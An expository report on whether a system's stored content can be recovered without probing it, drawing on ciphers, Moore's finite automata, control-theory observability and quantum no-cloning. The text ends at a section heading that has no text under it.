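# Whether a System's Stored Content Can Be Decoded Without Interacting With It

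## What it means to decode stored content without interacting

Anyone who knows the language can read a printed page without doing anything to it. But a stranger who wants to know a combination lock's number has to turn the dials until it opens, because locks with different numbers look alike from the front. Computers, brains, living cells and trained neural networks also carry traces of what has happened to them, and it is not obvious in advance which of these traces can be decoded without interacting with the system.

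Stored content is anything a past event left in a system that carries information about the event and can affect the system's later behaviour. A dent in a car door carries information about a collision, but it counts as stored content only if it changes how the door works. Decoding means working out the content from physical or behavioural evidence.

### Reading, watching, probing

An observer can try to decode a system's stored content in four ways. Static reading uses a record of the system's parts at one moment, such as a photograph of a page or a list of the voltages in a chip, without running the system. Passive observation records the system as it runs without adding anything to it, such as by filming a lock's owner opening it. Probing means supplying an input or disturbance of the observer's choosing and recording the response. Running a copy means probing a duplicate or simulation,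 which leaves the original untouched.

Whether an observer can decode a system's stored content without interacting with it depends on which record of the system the observer has. An X-ray of a combination lock's wheels would show where the notches sit, and someone who knows how such locks work could read the combination from it without trying any. So outsiders may have to probe a system only because they cannot yet see its parts. The claim that even a complete description of the parts would not determine the content is much stronger.

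Running a copy of a system falls between reading and probing, because it leaves the original unchanged but still involves trying inputs and observing the outputs. The strict form of the question, posed about gene networks in *Conversation #2 between Chris Fields, Richard Watson, and Mike Levin*, rules out probing a model as well as the original. A looser form allows running a copy and requires only that the parts and their rules contain enough information to determine the content. The strict form also requires a way to get the content from the record without simulating the behaviour.

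In this report, interacting with a system mainly means supplying inputs and using the system's responses to them. Physicists use the word more broadly. In their sense every measurement involves some interaction, since light has to bounce off the page and an electrode draws a little current, so nothing could be decoded without it. The narrower sense is not perfectly sharp either, because lamplight can be seen as an input and the reflected light as a response. But ink reflects light in the same way whether or not the text has any further use, whereas a combination lock opens only because the dialled number has lined up the notches inside it.

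Whether a system must be probed is also a separate question from whether reading it damages the content. A wrong guess at the lock's number leaves the number unchanged. The charred papyrus rolls from Herculaneum held text in ink that didn't have to be found by trial, but early attempts to unroll them broke many of the rolls. Disturbance, a change in the stored content caused by reading it, therefore has to be checked separately in each case. In quantum memories, the laws of measurement can make disturbance unavoidable, however careful the reader is.

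### State and parameters

Where a system's content is stored determines what a static record must include. A system's state is what changes as it runs, and its parameters are the fixed quantities that govern how it changes. Take a thermostat that switches the heating on when the room falls to 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21. At 20 degrees the switch may be on or off, and its position shows which of the two limits the room reached last. The switch's position is state, and the limits are parameters. An observer who sees that the switch is on but does not know the limits can tell very little about how cold the room has been.

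A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the split between a system's current state and its transition rules with a digital lock that takes in 0s and 1s and opens after the sequence 0-1-1-0. The lock's state records how much of that sequence the latest inputs match. If someone enters 0-1-1-0 and then a 1, the lock moves to the state for "0-1 so far", because those last two bits could be the start of a new attempt. The combination is stored in the transitions, the fixed rules for which state follows which. An observer who reads only the current state therefore learns something about the recent key presses but not how to open the lock. The observer could get the combination from the wiring diagram, which doesn't show what anyone has pressed.

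Whether something counts as state or as a parameter depends on the timescale. The thermostat's limits don't change all evening, but somebody set them, perhaps last winter, and they carry information about that event. Connections between brain cells count as parameters over a second and as state over a year. Neuroscientists use the word engram for the lasting physical change in a brain that carries a particular memory.

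### Why a decoder needs a key

Turning a record of parts into a message requires a rule, such as an alphabet, a file format, or a statistical model. This section calls any such rule a key. The one-time pad, a cipher that adds a fresh random letter to each letter of the message, shows how much a key can contribute.

A simple cipher numbers the letters A to Z from 0 to 25 and adds the message and key letter by letter, subtracting 26 whenever a sum passes 25. An eavesdropper who intercepts the ciphertext KXVMQ would get NORTH with the key XJETJ, SOUTH with SJBTJ, and BREAD with JGRMN. There are 26⁵ = 11,881,376 possible five-letter keys, and for every five-letter message, exactly one of them produces KXVMQ.

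A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext does not change the probability of any message. The textbook *Cryptography* gives the general theorem on perfect secrecy and credits it to Claude Shannon, who published *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* in 1949. When there are equal numbers of keys, messages and ciphertexts, a cipher has perfect secrecy if and only if all keys are equally likely and exactly one key encrypts each message to each ciphertext. On its own, KXVMQ reveals only the message's length.

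A decoding counts only if the content does not come from the key. Anyone can work backwards to a key that turns KXVMQ into BREAD, but then BREAD comes entirely from the key. To test for this, researchers can fix the key before looking at the item and check whether it also works on items that played no part in choosing it. A trained decoder, which is a statistical model fitted to predict content from recorded brain or network activity, is such a key, so researchers have to score it on recordings they kept out of the fitting. The key's length also matters, because a short key that decodes thousands of pages cannot have contained them all, whereas the key of a one-time pad is as long as its message and could supply all of it.

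In a one-time pad, the key and the ciphertext are each a random string on their own, and only the two together contain the message. The same may be true of a system's state and the parameters that govern it, in which case we can't narrow the content's location to either one.

### Whether any object can hold any content

Hilary Putnam took the worry about keys much further in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for which state follows which. If he was right, an observer could decode from a rock any memory that any such machine might have, and no decoding could be wrong.

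Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument before attacking it. The argument compares a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07, with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Signals from outside keep reaching the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice. We can label the conditions it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. If we then define *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and *b* as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock has gone through *a, b, a, b, a, b, a*, which matches the machine's sequence. Matching a different machine requires only a different grouping. Searle made a similar but simpler argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claiming that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the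 program's formal structure.

Putnam's grouping looks much like a one-time pad. Somebody draws up the key after the event, with an entry for every minute, and that key supplies everything machine-like about the rock. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* illustrates this with a list of whole numbers. If we pair step N of any computation with the number N, the list "implements" the computation, but the pairing only writes out the steps. The post argues that not all mappings are like this and uses computational complexity to distinguish them.

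Chalmers objects on causal grounds rather than on the ground that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is an unnatural state, since he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude it. He argues that the rock's steps must also hold when circumstances differ. Had the surroundings changed slightly at 12:03, the rock might have passed into some other state altogether, and the grouping does not guarantee what would have followed. A real machine also has rules for states that it did not visit on this occasion (from C go to D, for instance), and nothing in the rock corresponds to those. The rock matches only a trace, the sequence of states from a single run.

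A recording of a running system is also a trace. However long it is, it shows only the transitions that occurred, so passive observation may miss stored content that no event used. Probing can reveal some of the rest, and so can a static reading if the observer knows the rules well enough to work out what each state would lead to.

Chalmers concedes that his reply has limits. A rock with a clock (a part that runs reliably through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it) does implement every automaton that takes no input. The clock supplies the succession of states, and each new dial setting supplies a run from some state that the earlier runs missed. Inputs make this harder because the machine's future then branches. Even so, a system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. If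 such a system always prints zero, it also implements an automaton that tests numbers for primality and then prints zero whatever the result. This is a problem for decoding memory, because a decoder hopes to find a full log of the past, and here the log is compatible with very different accounts of what the machine does with it.

Chalmers avoids this problem by describing the machine's state as a set of parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, be able to vary independently, and change in response to the others as the machine's rules require. A system that doesn't really implement the machine can still meet these conditions, but only if each of its parts carries a copy of everything that all the parts held one step earlier. With three parts, such a system triples in size at every step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps, so none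 will be found in practice. Chalmers would like to exclude these systems in principle too, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves open how to define that requirement.

Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, falls back on the narrower claim that any open system implements the trace of a given automaton over a finite period. One can reasonably question whether unexercised possibilities matter to conscious experience. That objection has little force for memory, because stored content is by definition able to affect later behaviour, even if nothing ever uses it.

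Searle granted that a tighter definition of computation, one that requires causal relations among the states, would probably rule out the claim that a wall runs Wordstar. His deeper objection, which still applies to the tighter definition, was that a thing is a symbol only relative to somebody who treats it as one, and that being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical feature like mass. He contrasted computers with thermostats and carburettors, which people define by their physical effects. Stored content seems to belong with thermostats, since its definition mentions only a past event, what the event left behind, and an effect on later behaviour.

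Some freedom remains in how to label a system's states. An electronic gate whose output is high only when both its inputs are high computes AND if "high" is read as 1, and OR if "high" is read as 0. Every causal fact about the gate is the same under both readings, including what it would have done with different inputs. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* raises the general problem that one system may implement several automata at once, and Chalmers accepts that this happens. A memory's history, though, can settle labels that its structure leaves open. For example, a latch is a circuit that stays high or low after the pulse that set it has ended. If only pressing a doorbell drives the latch high, then "high" means that somebody rang the doorbell.

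### Access from inside and from outside

Suppose that the doorbell latch also controls a lamp in the hall. The lamp lights whenever the latch is high, and it needs no codebook because the wiring serves the same function as an outside observer's key. This is an example of first-person access, which is a system's use of its own stored content through its own retrieval processes. The term applies whether or not the system is conscious, so it covers both the hall lamp and a woman remembering her wedding. Third-person decoding is an outside observer's recovery of that content from measurements, and it requires the observer to obtain a key.

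A system is often better placed than an outside observer to identify its own content, but it may use content that it cannot report. A digital lock uses its combination at every key press but has no output that displays it. An engineer with the wiring diagram can read the combination in a minute.

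## Finite machines and control systems

The digital lock that opens after 0-1-1-0 is a finite automaton. Mathematicians can prove exactly what an outsider could learn about a machine this simple from its inputs and outputs. Edward Moore published the basic results in 1956. Control engineers later proved related results for systems whose quantities vary smoothly, such as motors and batteries.

### Moore's four-state machine

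Moore's best-known machine has four states and two inputs, 0 and 1. *Automata* (Calude and Calude, 2002) reproduces its diagram, which is equivalent to the table below. The output is also 0 or 1, which the table shows as a lamp that is off or on. Neither the state nor the lamp changes until an input arrives.

| Starting state | Lamp at the start | After input 0 | After input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
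| 1 | off | state 4, lamp on | state 3, lamp off |
| 2 | off | state 1, lamp off | state 3, lamp off |
| 3 | off | state 4, lamp on | state 4, lamp on |
| 4 | on | state 2, lamp off | state 2, lamp off |

Suppose a night porter leaves the machine in state 1, 2 or 3 to record which of three guests borrowed the master key. A clerk who knows the whole table later wants to find out which guest. The lamp is off and will stay off until somebody presses a button, so the clerk can learn only that the machine isn't in state 4 by watching it.

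The clerk can tell any two of the states apart. Input 0 separates 1 from 2, because the lamp comes on only if the machine was in state 1. Input 1 separates 1 from 3, and either input separates 2 from 3. But the machine could be in any of the three states, and the clerk has to press one of the buttons first. Pressing 0 sends states 1 and 3 to the same state, 4, so no later input can show which of them the machine started in. Pressing 1 merges states 1 and 2 in the same way.

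With luck, the clerk can identify the state. If the porter chose state 2, pressing 0 leaves the lamp off, which happens for no other candidate. Pressing 1 likewise identifies state 3. But if the porter chose state 1, no sequence of presses can confirm it.

One press does tell the clerk which state the machine is in now. After a 0, for example, a lit lamp means state 4 and an unlit one means state 1. But the record of who took the key is gone. With more presses the clerk could put the machine into any of its four states, but would have to know the original state to restore it. So anyone who can't see inside this machine has to probe it, and probing disturbs it.

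A second machine in the same state removes the difficulty. The clerk presses 0 on one and 1 on the other. If only the machine that received the 0 lights up, both were in state 1. If both light up, they were in state 3, and if neither does, they were in state 2. *Computational universes* notes that Moore separated experiments on a single machine from experiments on any number of identical copies, where the observer can discard a used machine and take a fresh one. The copies must share the same state as well as the same design. A new machine from the same factory would hold no information about the key, so either the porter must have set two machines or somebody must open the original and copy its state to another.

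Anyone who has the machine open can read its state, given a key that matches each arrangement of its parts to a state. Svozil's *Undecidability everywhere?* presents the problem as a game whose rules forbid the player to "screw open" the box or to copy it. Moore's result depends on those rules. It concerns an observer who has only two buttons and a lamp, and it gives no reason to doubt that the machine's parts determine its state.

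Opening a machine can reveal more than probing it. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, describe a machine with two states, each of which outputs 0 and stays unchanged when the input arrives. No experiment can distinguish the two states, though a look inside might. This difference is not stored content, because it cannot affect anything the machine does later. Calude and colleagues prove that merging all indistinguishable states produces a smallest machine with the same responses, and that this machine is unique apart from the names of its states. A complete set of responses from every state therefore determines everything about the machine that affects its output.

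The same paper summarises Moore's result as showing that it is impossible to determine an automaton's initial state, which is too broad. If Moore's machine had a separate lamp for each state, an observer could identify the initial state by looking at the lamps, without giving the machine any input.

### Machines the observer knows nothing about

The clerk had the machine's full table. Moore also considered an observer who has no table and no list of states, and proved that such an observer can never identify the machine with certainty by experiment. For any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that some further experiment would distinguish from it.

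A hypothetical box has one button and one lamp, and the lamp has stayed off through a thousand presses. The box may contain only a dead lamp, or it may also contain a counter that switches a working lamp on at press 1,001. One more press would distinguish these two cases, but if the lamp stayed off, the box could still contain a counter set to press 1,002.

Knowing a limit on the number of states would change this. If the box has at most 100 states, then within 100 presses it must have returned to an earlier state. With only one button, it will repeat the same loop forever, so a lamp that is still off will never come on. But pressing the button cannot establish the limit. Fields (2012) states in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that observations can set a lower bound on the size of a system's state space but not an upper one. So probing an unknown system can prove that it stores something,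 but not that it stores nothing else. Looking inside may do better, since a box that contains six two-way switches and no other changeable parts has at most 64 states.

Machines with unlimited memory are harder still. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007) cites work by Gold showing that even an observer who knows that a box computes some computable function has no general method for finding out which one. The paper adds that a box can be unpredictable even when its function is known, because no general procedure can decide whether a program will ever stop (the halting problem). Even someone with a complete listing of such a box's program and memory may therefore be unable to work out what the stored data will eventually make it do. With a finite machine, the reader can trace the table until a state repeats.

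W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, also wrote about sealed boxes in 1956, using the electrical engineering term "black box". *Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2014) describes Ashby's black box as a system that observers can study only from outside. They can send inputs, record outputs, and build and test models of the interior, but they cannot open the box to check. Different interiors can fit the same record. In Ashby's example, one system is a heavy wheel turned through a spring and slowed by liquid, and the other is an electrical circuit. With suitable component values, the circuit gives the same outputs as the wheel for every sequence of inputs.

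Ashby also saw that experimenters cannot always return a box to an earlier state. Investigating a new type of enemy mine may end in an explosion, and an animal that has learned something does not return to its untrained state. A psychologist who studies a species can use a new animal instead. But a new animal does not help someone who wants to know what one particular animal remembers, just as a new machine from the factory does not help the clerk.

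Ashby thought that all real objects are black boxes, and Fields develops the idea with the example of a laptop. Opening the case reveals sealed components, opening those reveals smaller ones, and the investigation eventually stops at parts whose insides nobody has examined. This is a good argument against claiming to know everything about a system, but a much weaker one against decoding its stored content by opening it, because the porter's record depends only on which of a few positions some relays are in. The clerk can see those positions without knowing what the relays are made of.

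Fields also concludes from Moore's theorem that a finite record cannot establish that all its entries came from the same system. He imagines an observer whose only instrument is a Geiger counter. It typically shows 3 counts per second both at one metre from a 100-microcurie cobalt source and at two metres from a 400-microcurie caesium source, so somebody could swap the sources without changing the record. Likewise, the clerk can't tell from the lamp whether someone replaced the machine overnight.

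Fields argues that several limits in quantum theory, including the ban on copying an unknown quantum state, are special cases of Moore's theorem. He also stresses that scientists can still build and test models. The theorem rules out only the claim that a model is complete.

### Systems that vary smoothly

Control engineers call a system observable if its outputs over some period, together with any known inputs, determine the state it started in. Take a trolley that glides along a rail without friction while a sensor reports its position. Its state consists of its position x₁ and its speed x₂. Writing a prime for "rate of change of", we have

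x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = 0, with output y = x₁.

A photograph of the trolley shows its position but not its speed. An observer can get both from a short film, without pushing the trolley, because the speed is the slope of the recorded position over time.

Kalman's rank test generalises this to any linear system, meaning one of the form x′ = Ax and y = Cx, where x lists the n state variables, y is the output, and A and C are tables of fixed numbers. The output is Cx, its rate of change is CAx, the rate of change of that is CA²x, and so on. Stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. If its rank is n, the output and its rates of change determine x uniquely, so the system is observable. If the rank is lower, some different starting states produce the same output.

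For the trolley, C is the row (1 0) and CA is the row (0 1), so the rank is 2 and the recording is enough to determine both position and speed. If the sensor reported speed instead of position, C would be (0 1) and CA would be (0 0). The rank would then be 1, and no recording, however long, would reveal the trolley's position. ISAE-SUPAERO's *demo observability* derives the test from these rates of change and notes that this assumes perfect differentiation. Real sensors are noisy, so an observer needs a longer recording in practice.

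Pushing the trolley would not help an observer who has only the speed sensor. A known push changes the output by the same amount whatever the starting state, so the observer can subtract that change and recover the output the trolley would have produced without the push. Two starting states a and b give outputs that differ by Ce^(At)(a − b), which does not depend on the input. *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (2015) states that, as a result, if two states of a linear system are distinguishable at all, their outputs differ under every input. An observer who knows a linear system's equations can therefore learn as much about its state by watching it as by probing it.

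Nonlinear systems can behave differently, and it takes only a small change to the example. Suppose that a motor now drives the cart. Let u be the voltage applied to the motor and x₂ the speed that the cart gains per volt, which depends on the gear that somebody last selected:

x₁′ = u·x₂, x₂′ = 0, with output y = x₁.

If u = 0, the cart stands still in every gear, so a film of it cannot reveal x₂, however long it runs. If u = 1, the slope of the position record is x₂. For example, if the cart moves from 3.0 metres to 3.8 metres in two seconds, x₂ is 0.4 metres per second per volt. With the gearbox shut, the observer therefore has to interact with the system to find x₂. The test does not change the gear, and applying −1 volt for two seconds returns the cart to 3.0 metres.

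The observer also doesn't have to choose the input. Someone who films the cart while another person drives it can work out x₂ from the film and a record of the voltage. This passive observation works because the system happened to receive a useful input. A mechanic could instead find x₂ by opening the gearbox and looking.

The equations alone are enough to determine whether some input would reveal a variable. In the motor example, the output changes at a rate of x₂ per unit of input, so states with different values of x₂ must respond differently to some voltage. *An observability result related to active sensing* (2022) considers systems in which the inputs enter linearly. It collects the output functions and all rates of change of this kind, including rates of change of rates of change. If any of these quantities differs between two states, some input distinguishes them. The converse also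 holds if all the functions involved are analytic, meaning that near every point a power series gives their values, which rules out functions that are constant over one stretch and then begin to vary.

There is no simple equivalent of Kalman's test for general nonlinear systems, as *Geometric Aspects of Observability of Hypergraphs* (2024) points out, and there are several competing notions of observability. Much of the theory determines only whether an observer can distinguish a state from nearby states, which may not be enough to identify the state. For example, if a quantity x never changes and a sensor reports x², the observer can distinguish 3 from 3.1 but not 3 from −3.

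Even when some input separates each pair of states, each pair might need a different input. Sussmann (1978), in *Single-input observability of continuous-time systems*, called an input universal for a system if it distinguishes every pair of states that some input can distinguish. For the motor, every continuous voltage signal except constant zero is universal. Grasselli and Isidori had shown in 1977 that universal inputs exist for observable bilinear systems, a class that includes the motor. According to *Exponential stabilizability and observability at the target imply semiglobal exponential stabilizability* (2024), Sussmann proved that they exist for analytic systems generally, under a few further assumptions. He also proved that universality is generic, which roughly means that non-universal inputs are exceptional.

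The result doesn't help decode states that no input can distinguish. It applies only to a system whose equations the observer knows, and an input that is universal for one system may fail for another. Sontag, a control theorist, notes in lecture slides that no single analytic input works for all analytic systems. The slides also don't account for computing effort or randomness, so a universal input may separate two states by a difference too small for any instrument to detect.

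Exceptional inputs occur in practice more often than the word "generic" suggests. Once a controller has brought the cart to rest, it applies zero volts, and the output then carries no information about x₂. *Avoiding observability singularities in output feedback bilinear systems* (2019) adds perturbations to the control law to keep the system observable while the controller steers it.

Animals make more exploratory movements when their senses are less acute. *An observability result related to active sensing* hypothesizes that these movements supply the varying input an animal needs to estimate its own state from its sensors. If so, an outsider who records both the movements and the sensory signals can use the inputs the animal has already provided.

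### Whether Moore's machine obeys an uncertainty principle

Sussmann's theorem has no counterpart for Moore's machine, where every pair of states is distinguishable but no single experiment distinguishes them all. Both of the machine's buttons merge states, and if two possible starting states merge before their outputs differ, the clerk can't distinguish them by any later press. Smooth differential equations never carry two different states to the same state in a finite time under the same input, so an uninformative input only delays the observer of the cart. A finite machine has the same advantage if each of its buttons sends different states to different states. The remaining candidates then stay distinct after every press, and the observer can keep separating pairs of them until only one is left.

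Moore's theorem interested physicists because it resembles quantum mechanics. Calude and Calude describe it as a discrete analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be fixed. In Moore's machine, pressing 0 shows whether the machine was in state 2, and pressing 1 shows whether it was in state 3. If the answer to one question is no, the other can no longer be answered. (Calude and Calude use states 1 and 2 for the competing questions, but no experiment on this machine can confirm state 1.) Finkelstein, who rediscovered Moore's paper, named the effect "computational complementarity".

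A three-state machine described in *Computational universes* and *Undecidability everywhere?* shows the effect more plainly. Each of its inputs, 1, 2 and 3, tests whether the machine is in the state with the same number. The machine outputs 1 if it was in that state and 0 otherwise, then goes to that state in either case. A correct guess therefore leaves the machine unchanged, but a wrong guess erases the original state, and any further input only reveals what the observer last asked. In *Finite automata models of quantized systems*, Svozil identifies this combination as the defining feature of complementarity, where different inputs reveal different properties of the initial state but also send the machine to a state that doesn't depend on it.

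The effect comes in degrees. Calude and Calude distinguish machines in which each state has some experiment that separates it from all the others from machines in which only pairs can be separated. Moore's machine is of the second, weaker kind because no single experiment separates state 1 from all the others. If its lamp is rewired to light in state 3 instead of state 4, every state has such an experiment. With the lamp off, pressing 1 tests for state 4, pressing 0 and then 1 tests for state 1, and pressing 0, 0 and 1 tests for state 2. The clerk could then always identify the guest. A lit lamp means state 3, and if the lamp is off, pressing 0 and then 1 lights it for state 2 but not for state 1. If the porter might also have used state 4, the clerk could still confirm a correct suspicion about any of the four states, but no single experiment would be certain to find the right one, because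 the first press of 1 always sends two of the three states that leave the lamp off to the same state.

Finkelstein's automaton shares some abstract structure with quantum systems. *Factory of realities* (2016) reports that the properties an observer can test on the automaton obey a logic similar to that of a particle with spin 1/2, one of the simplest quantum systems. But the automaton's uncertainty, unlike the uncertainty principle, depends on a design choice. Rewiring a lamp changes how much the clerk can find out, and giving every state its own lamp removes the uncertainty altogether. Also, once the clerk has pressed a button and knows the machine's present state, every later response is predictable, whereas even complete knowledge of a particle's quantum state leaves the results of some measurements unpredictable.

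A system can show complementarity without quantum randomness. *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (2015) constructs a toy automaton that always has definite values and still shows complementarity. When an experimenter repeats the same preparation and test on it indefinitely, the results form a sequence that a computer program could generate.

Calude and Calude themselves warn against taking the analogy with quantum systems too far. Moore's machine was in a definite state before anyone interacted with it, and a person who opened it could have seen which one. Kochen and Specker proved that assuming the same about quantum systems leads to a contradiction.

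## Quantum memories and measurement disturbance

Anyone who opens Moore's machine can see which state it is in. Opening a quantum memory does not give the same access, because every way of inspecting its parts is a measurement, and quantum theory limits both what a measurement can reveal and how much of the original state survives it.

A single photon can store one bit in its polarisation, the direction in which its electric field oscillates, with horizontal for 0 and vertical for 1. Bennett and Brassard (2020), in *Quantum cryptography*, a reissue of their 1984 paper, describe what happens when a photon meets a polarising filter. If the photon is polarised at angle α and the filter's axis is at angle β, the photon passes with probability cos²(α − β), and otherwise the filter absorbs it. A photon that passes emerges with polarisation β, whatever α was, so measuring it again with a second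 filter gives no further information about α.

### Why no device can copy an unknown state

A second machine in the same state solved the clerk's problem with Moore's machine. A large supply of identical photons would solve it here, since the clerk could send them through filters at many angles and estimate α as closely as necessary. But no device can produce that supply from one photon in an unknown state.

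Write |H⟩ for a horizontal photon and |V⟩ for a vertical one. A photon at any other angle is in a superposition a|H⟩ + b|V⟩, where a² + b² = 1. At 45 degrees, for example, a and b are both 1/√2. Suppose that a copier T takes in a photon and a blank, |0⟩, and works correctly on horizontal and vertical photons:

T|H⟩|0⟩ = |H⟩|H⟩ and T|V⟩|0⟩ = |V⟩|V⟩.

Quantum processes are linear, which means that the result for a sum is the sum of the results for its parts. So for the superposition, the copier must give

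T(a|H⟩ + b|V⟩)|0⟩ = a|H⟩|H⟩ + b|V⟩|V⟩.

Two genuine copies would instead be in the state

(a|H⟩ + b|V⟩)(a|H⟩ + b|V⟩) = a²|H⟩|H⟩ + ab|H⟩|V⟩ + ab|V⟩|H⟩ + b²|V⟩|V⟩.

The two results agree only if a or b is zero. For a photon at 45 degrees, the copier produces an entangled pair, in which neither photon has a definite polarisation of its own. Copying also disturbs the original, which now passes a 45-degree filter only half the time.

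*Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem* (Ortigoso 2017) gives this proof and traces its history. Physicists usually credit the theorem to Wootters and Zurek and to Dieks, who published it separately in 1982 in response to Herbert's proposal to send signals faster than light by copying photons. Ortigoso found an explicit proof in a 1970 article by James Park, who was asking whether a measurement could leave a system undisturbed. If someone could copy the system's state, they could learn it by measuring the copy and leave the original undisturbed. Park showed that an unknown quantum state can't be copied, so the option this report calls running a copy isn't available for such a state.

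The theorem allows classical records such as books to be copied. The copier T works perfectly on |H⟩ and |V⟩ because they are orthogonal, so a suitable measurement can always tell them apart. Ortigoso quotes the textbook explanation by Nielsen and Chuang, who treat the different states of a classical record as orthogonal quantum states. *On the Origin of Quantum Uncertainty* (Adami, 2020) similarly explains that a classical measurement copies the system's state onto the measuring device, while the same operation applied to a superposition entangles the system with the device.

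### A bit in one of two bases

Suppose the porter tosses a coin for each bit to choose between two codes. The rectilinear code is the one above, with 0 degrees for 0 and 90 degrees for 1. The diagonal code uses 45 degrees for 0 and 135 degrees for 1. Physicists call each pair of orthogonal states a basis. The clerk knows both codes but not the result of each toss, so the clerk picks a basis at random, measures the photon, and replaces it with one that has the measured polarisation.

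Half the time the clerk picks the right basis and gets the right bit. Otherwise the photon's polarization is at 45 degrees to the measurement basis, and since cos² 45° = 1/2, the result is random and matches the stored bit half the time. The clerk therefore gets the right bit with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%. If the porter later checks the photon in its original basis, the bit is wrong in half the cases where the clerk picked the wrong basis, so the overall error rate is 25%. An untouched photon would give no errors. Over 20 photons, the chance that the porter finds no errors is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%.

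The clerk could instead measure at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the two polarisations that mean 0. The result would be right about 85% of the time in either basis, but the clerk could never be sure of any single bit, and the later error rate would still be 25%. Bennett and Brassard state that no measurement can yield more than half a bit per photon on average, even to someone who learns the basis afterwards, and that a measurement yielding b bits causes an error in the later check with probability at least b/2.

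The basis is a key in the sense used earlier, but the reader needs it before measuring the photon. With an ordinary cipher, a spy can write down the ciphertext KXVMQ today and decrypt it whenever the key turns up. A clerk who waits until the porter reveals the photon's basis can read the bit with certainty and leave it unchanged, but measuring first may destroy it. Stephen Wiesner used this difference around 1970 to design banknotes that nobody could forge. Each note would contain a series of two-state quantum systems, or qubits, whose settings only the bank knew. The bank could check a note as often as it liked, but a forger who tried to copy one would damage it.

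### What information costs

Banaszek, in *Fidelity balance in quantum operations*, derives a trade-off that holds for every possible measurement on a system in a completely unknown state. It uses two averages. The operation fidelity F is the probability that the system would pass a test for its original state after the measurement. The estimation fidelity G is the same probability for a system prepared according to the observer's best guess. For a system with d distinguishable levels,

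√(F − 1/(d+1)) ≤ √(G − 1/(d+1)) + √((d−1)(2/(d+1) − G)).

A photon's polarisation has d = 2. An observer who does nothing leaves F at 1 and has to guess blindly, so G is 1/2. The best possible measurement raises G to 2/3 but also reduces F to 2/3. Gentler measurements fall in between. Raising G to 0.6 can lower F by as little as 0.067, to 0.933, but going from there to the maximum G lowers F by a further 0.267. Banaszek also shows that some operation reaches the limit for every value of G, so no tighter inequality is possible. For two-outcome measurements on a qubit, *Limitations on sharing Bell nonlocality between sequential pairs of observers* (2021) finds a simpler, equivalent form, in which the squares of a measurement's strength and its reversibility add up to at most 1.

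A small change in a system's physical state can mean a large loss of content. In *Quantum State Disturbance vs. Information Gain*, Fuchs and Peres consider a bit stored in one of two non-orthogonal states. In one of their examples, the states correspond to polarisations only 18 degrees apart, so even the best measurement gives little information about the bit. If an observer extracts all of that information with as little disturbance as possible, a later test for the original state fails only about 2% of the time, according to their formula. But a second observer can then get less than a hundredth of the information about the bit that was originally available.

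The same observer could instead send on a horizontal or vertical photon, depending on the result. The test for the original state would then fail 45% of the time, but the second reader could get all the information about the bit that was ever available. Fuchs and Peres conclude that the best measure of disturbance depends on the application. For a memory, the relevant measure is how much a later reader can still find out about the past event.

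### The uncertainty relation is about something else

People often explain all of this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which covers two different facts. In his 1927 paper, translated as *The Physical Content of Quantum Kinematics and Mechanics*, Heisenberg argued that measuring an electron's position disturbs its momentum. He imagined finding the position with a gamma-ray microscope. Light of a shorter wavelength gives a sharper position, but each photon that bounces off the electron also changes its momentum more. The error in position multiplied by the change in momentum is roughly Planck's constant, h.

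The relation in modern textbooks, Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2, where ħ is h divided by 2π, has a different meaning. Fuchs and Peres explain that it concerns a large number of systems prepared in the same way. Experimenters measure position on some and momentum on others, and the spreads of the two sets of results, Δx and Δp, obey the relation. No system undergoes both measurements, so one measurement cannot have disturbed the result of the other.

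The textbook uncertainty relation limits what the porter can write to a memory. He or she cannot prepare a particle with both an exact position and an exact momentum, just as no polarisation gives certain results in both the rectilinear and the diagonal basis. The trade-off between information and disturbance limits reading, even though the porter knows exactly what state the photon is in.

### Measurements that preserve the content

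Gisin, Ribordy and colleagues, in *Quantum Cryptography*, list "Every measurement perturbs the system" among the rules physicists teach their students, but make an exception for states compatible with the measurement. If a receiver knows that the sender encoded bits only in the rectilinear polarization basis, measuring a photon in that basis always gives its bit and need not change the photon. Fuchs and Peres make the same exception for any set of known orthogonal states.

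The measurement in this case has to be a non-demolition measurement, which leaves the measured quantity unchanged so that repeating the measurement gives the same result. Many ordinary instruments don't meet this condition. For example, a light detector that absorbs a photon shows that the photon was there but leaves nothing to measure a second time.

A non-demolition measurement can also leave other quantities undisturbed. For instance, counting the photons in a pulse need not change their polarisation. *Intercept-resend attacks in the Bennett-Brassard 1984 quantum key distribution protocol* describes an eavesdropper who uses a non-demolition measurement on pulses of weak laser light without introducing errors into the signal. If a pulse contains two photons of the same polarisation, the eavesdropper can keep one and send on the other.

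A non-demolition measurement preserves the quantity it measures but can still destroy the stored content. If a bit is stored in a photon's diagonal polarization, a non-demolition measurement in the rectilinear basis leaves the photon horizontally or vertically polarized and erases the bit. Further rectilinear measurements will all agree with the first.

### Testing a bomb without exploding it

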